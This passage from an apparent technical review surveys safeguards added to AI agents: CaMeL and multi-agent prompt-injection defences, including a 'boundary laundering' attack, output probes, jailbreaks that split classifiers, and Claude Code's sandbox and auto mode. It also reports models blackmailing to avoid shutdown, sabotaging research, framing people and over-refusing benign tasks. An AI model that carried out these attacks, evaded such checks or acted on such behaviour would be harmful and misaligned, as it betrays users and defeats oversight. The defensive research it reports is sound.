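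The strength of an added check also depends on what the hook lets it do. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (*SAFESHIELD*, 2026) tested this on a chat system with a small language model, a simpler setup than an agent. They kept every check but cut the links between them. When the first check could record a rejection but not enforce it, the share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. When the last check could no longer see the documents behind an answer, its share of correct decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mainly because it blocked many more answers. Customers may therefore get much weaker protection from the same checks if a vendor's hook lets the checks only observe, or passes on a proposed action without its context.

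### A planner that never reads untrusted text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) deals with prompt injection by changing the agent's structure. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, and to let only the one that never sees untrusted text decide which tools to use. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague, CaMeL works like this:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result.
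2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes as a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before it sends the email, it checks a policy, such as whether the recipient may see data from that source.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add another email to the program. It might still corrupt a value that the program uses, such as an address, so CaMeL also needs the policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and calls the tags that the interpreter attaches to data "capabilities". It also points out that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as that something must eventually happen.

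The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service). It also includes 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through text planted in tool results. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to compare defences with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the published ones.

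| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Filter on tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, the agent completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), who designed CaMeL, reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that it used a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge per token, so the same work would cost nearly three times as much.

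Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a competing defence and reruns CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, 24 attacks succeeded against Progent, which limits an agent's privileges with programmable rules, and the agent completed 59 tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL with its policies on and off. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent became far less useful. Much of the protection therefore depends on policies that somebody has to write for each set of tools, and strict policies can make an agent nearly useless.

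CaMeL also needs tool descriptions that specify the format of each tool's output. An ordinary agent can look at a result before deciding what to do with it. CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that handles the result before the result exists, so it must know in advance whether a search returns a list, a table or a sentence. AgentDojo's default tool descriptions did not include this information, so researchers had to extend every description, both for the original evaluation and for a later study with several agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, regard this as a modest job that a developer does once for a given set of tools.

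That is fair for a benchmark with about 70 tools and one owner. In a product whose users connect tools from many suppliers, the developer may have no way to find out what each tool returns, and a supplier can change the format without warning. The Model Context Protocol now lets suppliers declare the format of a tool's output, but doesn't require them to. Developers can easily miss that these descriptions are missing until a safety method needs them, because the agent works well without them.

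Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan, however good the descriptions are. An agent that finds an unexpected error in a log may need a tool that nobody could have predicted, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. Parts of CaMeL can still be useful on their own. For example, the critic model that checks actions in Google's Chrome browser draws on it.

The filter in the table is much easier to retrofit. It is a language model that removes anything that looks like an instruction to the agent from each tool result, and it needs only the user's request and a place to intercept results. But it relies on a model recognising attacks, whereas CaMeL's separation holds even when the attack is unfamiliar. On Agent Security Bench, a different benchmark, 16% of attacks got past the filter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that several of these involved tools whose output looked harmless.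 The benchmark counts any use of those tools as an attack. A developer with an existing product could reasonably start with the filter and reserve a CaMeL-like design for narrow tasks where a successful attack would do serious damage.

### Guards that learn from users' reports

Both AgentSpec's rules and CaMeL's policies require someone to decide beforehand what an agent may do, which is difficult when the answer depends on local customs. For instance, colleagues may be allowed to share details for routine coordination, but not to share a client's insurance information with anyone who lacks a clear need for it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a guard to learn such distinctions after release. The guard is a general language model that allows or refuses each request. LiSA changes the text the guard reads and leaves its weights unchanged.

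Users report some of the guard's mistakes, and a larger model periodically turns the new reports into general policies in plain English. One such policy is that even people in confidential jobs may share public information. Where similar cases had opposite answers, the software also writes narrower rules to distinguish them. When a new request arrives, the software looks up a few policies and rules about similar situations and adds them to the guard's input.

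A single mistaken report could become a policy that affects hundreds of decisions. LiSA therefore counts the cases that support each general policy (s) and those that contradict it (c). It represents the policy's unknown accuracy by a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses the policy only if the 5th percentile of that distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the 5th percentile is 0.05^(1/(s+1)), so four supporting cases are just too few (0.549) and five are enough (0.607). A policy with one contradiction needs about seven supporting cases.

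Kim and colleagues simulated five or ten days of use on three benchmarks covering privacy and harmful requests. They measured macro-F1, which accounts for errors on both allowed and refused cases and equals 1 for a perfect guard. The average rose from 0.818 for the unchanged guard to 0.962 with LiSA. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of the reports, LiSA scored 0.917 with the evidence threshold and 0.854 without it.

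These are large gains for a method that barely changes the agent's harness. It needs a way for users to report mistakes and a record of the full case behind each report. The guard must also be able to follow extra written instructions, so a small classifier trained to output only "safe" or "unsafe" would not be enough.

The simulation's conditions favoured the method, however, because it reported every mistake at the end of each day and reversed reports at random. Real users notice when an agent refuses to do something but may never find out that it leaked a document, so their reports would mostly push the guard towards allowing more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late, related to one another or wrong in systematic ways. A new policy also starts with the support of every report in that day's batch that has the same correct answer, including reports about other matters,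 so a busy day could immediately push a poor policy over the threshold. A company using this method should probably have a person review any new policy that makes the guard more permissive.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Many products now divide work among several agents, with a lead agent that calls the others as if they were tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that securing each agent separately isn't enough to make such a system safe, although it looks like a convenient approach. Their work is a concrete example of Leveson's objection that safety is a property of the whole system.

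Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent in charge treated the records as untrusted and had them summarised without letting its planner read them, but then put the summary into a message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats any message from the agent in charge as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step to its program to send the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if users can freely ask agents to combine tools, some request to any such team with at least one untrusted source will let outside text shape an agent's plan.

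Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions, which the receiving planner can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and data is passed along with a record of where it came from. They then split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each set-up.

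| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Securing each agent separately stopped nearly all of the attacks that had succeeded. The few that remained were all cases of boundary laundering, and the new channel stopped those. Two older models account for almost all of the average in the first column. The agents ran without data policies, so the experiment was more a test of whether an attack could add steps to a plan than of whether it could corrupt the data inside one.

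On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the separate channels reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these two losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, respectively. If that pattern continues, this kind of safeguard will reduce task completion less as models improve.

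The change to the interface is small. An agent that used to accept one piece of text now also accepts a set of named values. But both the sender and the receiver have to adopt the new format, so another company's agent that accepts only text could not use it. A developer who expects agents to call one another would do well to separate instructions from data in the first version, when only a few parts depend on the format.

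Teams can also become less safe without any attacker. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

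Teams of agents often made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a task involving a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

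Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager had divided the job into eight modules, and the programmers mostly stayed within their own. The programmers tested the finished system less often than a single agent did and were less likely to fix the harm when they found it. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repair, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84%. This explanation fit the recommender less well.

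Several obvious additions, including a group chat, reviewers for each module, and reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system, did not reliably help. The most reliable addition combined a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work with a safety lead who had the authority to change any file. The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as the right one, but it suggests that attaching a reviewer to every module, the easiest retrofit in a modular system, can fail to address the main problem.

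The safety lead conflicts with the common advice to give each agent as little access as possible. An agent that can change every file is an attractive target for prompt injection. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their lead direct access to the files. A compromise could let the lead read and test everything but put its changes through the same checks as any other agent's.

### Why most alarms can be false

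Ge's warning about mistaken blocks when attacks are rare applies to any check, and a short formula shows how large the problem is. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is:

(h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Suppose a check flags 90% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones. If 1% of actions are harmful, then out of 10,000 actions, the check flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 387 flagged actions, or about 23%, are harmful.

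| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct alarms per 10,000 actions | False alarms per 10,000 actions | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 150 | 97% |
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 77% |
| 1% | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 300 | 3% |

About half of the calls in Ge's main test were malicious, so the test is close to the top row. Ge used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. In the Chinese version, it caught 93% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one call in a hundred were malicious, the share of its blocks that were correct would also be about 23%.

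Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. If a check caught every harmful action but kept the same 3% false-positive rate, only 25% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.3% would raise that share to 75%. False alarms also add up over a long task. At a 3% false-positive rate, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 95% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent.

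A second check placed behind the first tends to make the same mistakes. In Ge's Chinese test, one judge wrongly blocked 34.1% of harmless calls and another 3.2%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both block the same harmless call about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 1.9% of the time. In the English version, the figure was 6.7%, compared with 2.9% for unrelated errors. Two judges are still better than one, but a developer who multiplies their error rates will overestimate the improvement.

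The harm from a false alarm depends on how the harness responds. If it sends the action to a slower, more careful check, the user may lose only a second or two. If it asks the user each time, people may start approving requests without reading them, and the safeguard then protects very little. An alarm that is right 23% of the time is better used to trigger a closer check than to shut the agent down.

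### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark's attacks usually stay the same, while real attackers change methods when one stops working. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL would protect that model from a better attacker. But they point to a large public competition in which attackers got past every leading model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues regard weak attacks as the most important flaw in current benchmarks. They propose tests that start with standard attacks and, when those fail, use a language model to keep rewriting them against the particular defence.

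The scoring can also mislead. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the benchmark could count an attack as successful when an agent merely quoted a hotel review word for word, because it looked for a certain string of text. Some cases have no clear answer. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a document, the document is supposed to determine the payment, and a record of where the data came from doesn't show whether the bill is forged. Garby and colleagues found that four separately designed defences all ran into such cases.

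Developers can also fit a check to a test, even with good intentions. Yang's system reached 95% accuracy with the rules meant for real use, and 97% with four more rules that matched website names invented for the benchmark. Yang treats the lower figure as the main result, but not every developer will. Models can adapt to tests too. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. Such refusals make an agent look less useful than it would be in an ordinary office.

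CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks in its published result but 30% in a later rerun, which shows how much can depend on the set-up. A company that adds the same design to its own agent may get a different result again. Benchmark agents begin each task with a clean record and a fixed list of tools, whereas a live agent may have months of saved sessions in an old format, customers' own code attached to its hooks and new tools arriving every week. The experiments measured attacks stopped and tasks completed, but not how long an engineering team would need to fit a check to such a system or how often it would have to repair the check afterwards.

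## Experiments that retrain, patch or replace the model

Checks around a model can stop an agent from deleting a colleague's branches, but the model will keep proposing the deletion. Other failures, such as slanting a report to please the user, may involve no rule-breaking tool call for a check to catch. Fixing such failures requires changing the model itself, the least modular part of an agent.

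### Why a change to the weights spreads

An engineer can rewrite the file that runs an agent's commands without changing the rest of the harness, but the model has no separate part that handles deletion. It uses largely the same weights to write a poem and to write a command, and nobody can simply pick out the weights responsible for careless commands.

Training changes the weights in small steps. Suppose a developer trains a model on safety examples. Let L_A be the model's error on those examples and L_B its error on something else, such as ordinary programming. The gradient ∇L_A is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise L_A fastest, so each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. With a step size of η, the effect on programming is approximately:

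change in L_B ≈ −η × (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

Programming improves if the product in brackets is positive, meaning that the same change reduces both errors, and gets worse if the product is negative. It stays the same only if the product is zero, and nothing about training on safety examples makes that likely. Developers can mix in programming examples, but this protects only the behaviour they thought to include.

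Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can have side effects much broader than its training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code, produced a broadly misaligned model.

Some researchers are trying to make a model's weights modular. A July 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to isolate dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses) in parts of a model that developers can switch on or off. Because the method works during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it doesn't help with a model already in use.

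### New alignment training

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had worked for a chatbot but didn't carry over well to an agent.

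Researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested the results in three fictional scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
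| The same, with the model reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data, ordinary conversations in which a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, looked least like the test. But it matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text and gave the best overall score on a broader automated audit. Training on temptations similar to the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on that audit. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such temptations. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

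When a developer trains a model on data close to a test, the test stops being a way to detect the problem, even though most of the problem remains. A team that retrains a model in response to an incident should keep some tests out of the training data, preferably ones that look quite different from the incident.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data worked because it taught reasons as well as correct behaviour. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers say they do not fully understand why some of these methods work.

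A fix also has to last through any later training. In tests on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. But those tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so training that rewards only finished work would be a harder test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found retraining fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure. Anthropic did not test whether those fixes last through extensive training on other tasks either.

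*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience in December, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that some training carries over to some unfamiliar tests. Developers still can't tell in advance how broadly a given fix will generalize. In July 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) described four more failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

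### Patches, steering and probes

A developer can also leave the finished weights unchanged and add a patch to them. A common kind of patch, called low-rank adaptation, uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the patch contains only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The developer can store the patch separately and remove it if it causes problems. While it is in place, though, it can affect the model's response to any input, so even a small patch can have large side effects.

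Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. At a chosen layer, the software adds αv to the activations h. The vector v might be the average difference between the activations for honest and dishonest answers, and α sets the strength. Steering has little effect if α is too small, but raising α too far can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

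A probe is a kind of hook inside the model that only reads the activations, so it cannot change the model's behaviour unless other software acts on its score. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

Anthropic uses a probe in its second generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The first generation used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

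Attackers later found ways to exploit the division between the two classifiers. They could scatter a dangerous question among the functions of a computer program, or get the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. Neither classifier read both the input and the output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. It used 50% more compute than the older pair, so the team looked for a way to screen conversations first with less compute.

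In the final system, a probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
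|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, if the older pair still added about 24%. It would add less because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

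Each training label applied to a whole conversation, but the probe had to score the conversation as it unfolded. A conversation that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin like a chemistry lesson. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm. In training, they also gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. This let the probe give a harmless opening a low score even if the conversation later became dangerous.

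The probe also reduces the overlap in mistakes that Ge found between two judges. Its scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers did.

The evidence that the final system uses less computation is stronger than the evidence that it protects better. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on it. At the older pair's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, but they would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The tests concerned questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe for careless deletions would need its own labelled examples, and whether a deletion is careless often depends on what the user meant.

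When the model changes, the developer has to refit whatever depends on its internals:

| Addition | What it depends on | Work needed for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight patch | Particular tables of weights | Train a new patch and test for side effects |
| Steering | A direction in the activations | Find the direction and strength again |
| Probe | Activations, here from every layer | Retrain it and reset its threshold |
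| Separate text classifier | The text of the exchange | Retest it, and retrain it if attacks get through |

Refitting a probe can take fairly little work because the labelled conversations are reusable. Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of their examples were enough. Other tools that read activations require more work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable sentences. It revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study and are then trained with reinforcement learning. A new model would probably need a new pair.

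Lindsey thinks tools that read a model's activations are becoming more urgent, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. But customers who use a model through an API, which only exchanges text with the developer's servers, cannot add probes, steering or patches.

### Replacing the model under the same harness

Product makers who can't alter a model can still replace it. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a software layer that hides the differences between models from the rest of the agent, much as an operating system hides the differences between processors. Such a layer can translate message formats, but it can't ensure that the new model will be as cautious as the old one about an ambiguous request.

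Robotics offers a controlled experiment on staged upgrades, although it doesn't involve a language model. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, simulated a robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Over six rounds, the modules received new versions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made faulty. One system installed every new version at once. Another put each version through several stages:

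1. Software checked whether the version fitted the existing interface and permissions, behaved much like the old version, and still allowed recovery from failures.
2. The version ran alone in a sandbox.
3. It ran in shadow mode, receiving the same live inputs as the old version without controlling the arm.
4. If it passed, it took control under continued monitoring, and the software could restore the old version.

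Qin and colleagues give an example of a fault that a check on each action would miss. A new grasping module succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment step. Every movement stays within the permitted force, but near-violations become more common, and the recovery procedure no longer works because it relied on the alignment step.

After six rounds, the averages over 15 simulated runs were:

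| | No upgrades | Upgrades without checks | Upgrades with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The reduction in unsafe activations is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The 5.5-point difference in task success is less certain (p = 0.094), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of that size. Upgrades without checks improved success by 7.4 points over no upgrades, while upgrades with checks improved it by only 1.9. On these averages, the checks eliminated the unsafe activations but also removed about three quarters of the gain in task success from upgrading.

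Shadow mode was worthwhile because 40% of the problems found in testing did not show up in the sandbox. When the researchers disturbed the sensors, the arm's timing or the positions of objects after an upgrade, rolling back to the old version restored safe operation only about 80% of the time.

The researchers designed the faults to match what they were checking, so the checks may do worse against unanticipated faults. Qin and colleagues argue that the same stages could work for a new version of a whole model, but they did not test this. Shadow mode would be harder with a language-model agent, because each step depends on the result of the last. A new model can propose a different command, but unless the harness runs it somewhere, nobody learns what the model would have done next. Rollback can restore the old model if the provider still offers it, but it can't restore deleted branches or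 remove misleading notes that the new model saved in memory.

### How closely models and harnesses fit together

If models and harnesses were fully modular, a better harness would help every model by about the same amount. Researchers can measure departures from this with a simple difference. Let S(m, h) be the success rate of model m in harness h. For two models and two harnesses, the interaction is:

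I = [S(m₁, h₁) − S(m₁, h₂)] − [S(m₂, h₁) − S(m₂, h₂)]

A value near zero means that changing the harness has about the same effect on both models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used an automated method to build harnesses for fixing software security flaws. Compared with a basic harness, one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 percentage points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2, an interaction of 36.7 points. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from a harness built for it.

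The performance of commercial agents similarly depends on which model is paired with which harness. *EvoX* (2026) compared six harnesses on six models. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code (74.8%), and GPT-6 Astra completed the most in OpenAI's Codex (80.2%). In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations, Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in the OpenHands harness but lost in three other harnesses, by as much as 30 points in Pi. A company that chooses a model from a public ranking may therefore find that the models rank differently in its own product.

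A vendor's own harness isn't always the best choice, though. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that a MiniMax model running in OpenAI's Codex outperformed both vendor pairings it was compared with on one benchmark. In *HarnessNet* (2026), researchers developed a harness with one small model, then replaced the model with two others. Both benefited from the harness. One of them, from a different model family, completed 68.8% of the tasks with the harness but failed most of them without one.

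These results fit the idea that training a model with its harness makes the two harder to separate, but they don't establish it. Vendors also write harnesses around the habits of models they know well, which could produce the same advantage. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one inside the harness and one outside it, and then run both copies in several harnesses. It should also measure safety, because the comparisons above concern task success, and a pairing that completes more tasks may take more or fewer dangerous actions. Until there is better evidence, a company that changes the model or the harness should repeat its safety tests on the new pair.

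### The case for training safety into the model

Integral training, in which a developer trains the model and harness together, can use the full ability of both without restricting them to an interface designed for other products. The larger advantage for safety is that trained behaviour stays with the model, even in an agent with no hooks or sandbox. It doesn't need an extra model to judge every tool call, and it can help in situations that nobody has written a rule for. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* improved behaviour with tools even though it contained only conversations.

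Training also reduces the harm that gets past external checks. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 22% of tempting situations and a check stops 90% of the attempts. Harm then occurs in 2.2% of those situations. If training reduces the attempts to 3% and the check still stops 90% of them, harm occurs in only 0.3%. The real gain could be smaller, since the attempts that remain after training may be the hardest to recognise.

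For failures of judgement, such as giving misleading advice or misreading a user's wishes, training is often the better way to add safety later, and it may be the only practical one. It is less suitable for exact limits, because a trained reluctance to delete things has to survive each new round of training, whereas a restricted credential works the same way after every update. A company that switches to a cheaper model also loses the old model's trained caution, though it keeps its hooks, logs and sandbox. It may not notice the loss until something goes wrong, because the new model accepts the same requests and returns responses in the same format.

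## Safeguards added to coding and browser agents

A company that adds a safeguard to an agent already in use has to deal with its customers' settings, scripts and habits, which benchmarks leave out. Claude Code is the best-documented case because Anthropic published figures as it changed how the agent gets permission to act. Most of those figures come from tests that Anthropic ran or paid for.

### From approval prompts to a sandbox

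Claude Code could originally read files and run a few harmless commands on its own, but it asked the user before editing a file or running anything else. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even a careful reviewer would approve most requests, since most are harmless. But this means that users answer dozens of questions for each one that matters, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them.

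Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, which it announced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the working folder and can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination against a list of approved sites. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also cover any script or program that a command starts. Anthropic argues that both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out a stolen key without the network limit, and could tamper with the system and escape the sandbox without the file limit. Commands in the sandbox run without a permission prompt, which cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

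The sandbox was a fairly modular retrofit. It wraps the tool that runs commands, and Anthropic published the code so that other developers could put it around their own agents. But users had more to configure, because each new capability needed its own settings. Tasks that required open network access or the host machine couldn't run inside the sandbox.

A sandbox also can't check whether the user wanted something done, so it would let an agent delete every file in the project. The web version of Claude Code adds a program that handles all traffic with the code repository and checks, among other things, that the agent pushes only to the branch chosen for the session. Git, the usual tool for managing such repositories, sends the deletion of a shared branch as a kind of push, so a rule like this should also protect a colleague's branches if the agent misunderstands a request to delete "old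 branches".

Many users simply turned the permission prompts off. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's next safeguard therefore had to be convenient enough for users to choose it over skipping the checks.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for one business plan. In this mode, a classifier decides whether an action may run. The harness already paused at this point for the user's approval and could handle either answer, so Anthropic could have the classifier answer instead of the user without redesigning the surrounding loop.

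Customers could also add a check at the same point through a hook. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who built a similar safeguard before auto mode existed. The engineer's hook sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and sent the rest to a person on Slack. One person could prototype this because the vendor already supported hooks. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

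Auto mode handles an action in several steps:

1. Fixed rules approve the routine cases. Tools that only read run at once, and so do commands the user has approved in advance. Edits to files inside the project folder also go through, because the user can review and reverse them later.
2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The filter is a language model that answers with a single token, block or allow, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
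3. If the filter blocks the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. It can overrule the filter. Since only the final instruction differs, the system can reuse most of the computation from the filter's reading.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives a refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, it stops.

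The filter would receive the deletion of shared branches as a shell command. Under the default rule in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the user must have named both the destructive operation and its target, so "Clean up old branches" is too vague to authorize the deletion.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by asserting that a branch was certainly its own. It removed the tool results because prompt injections arrive through them. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that the classifier, which hasn't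 seen the attack, will accept.

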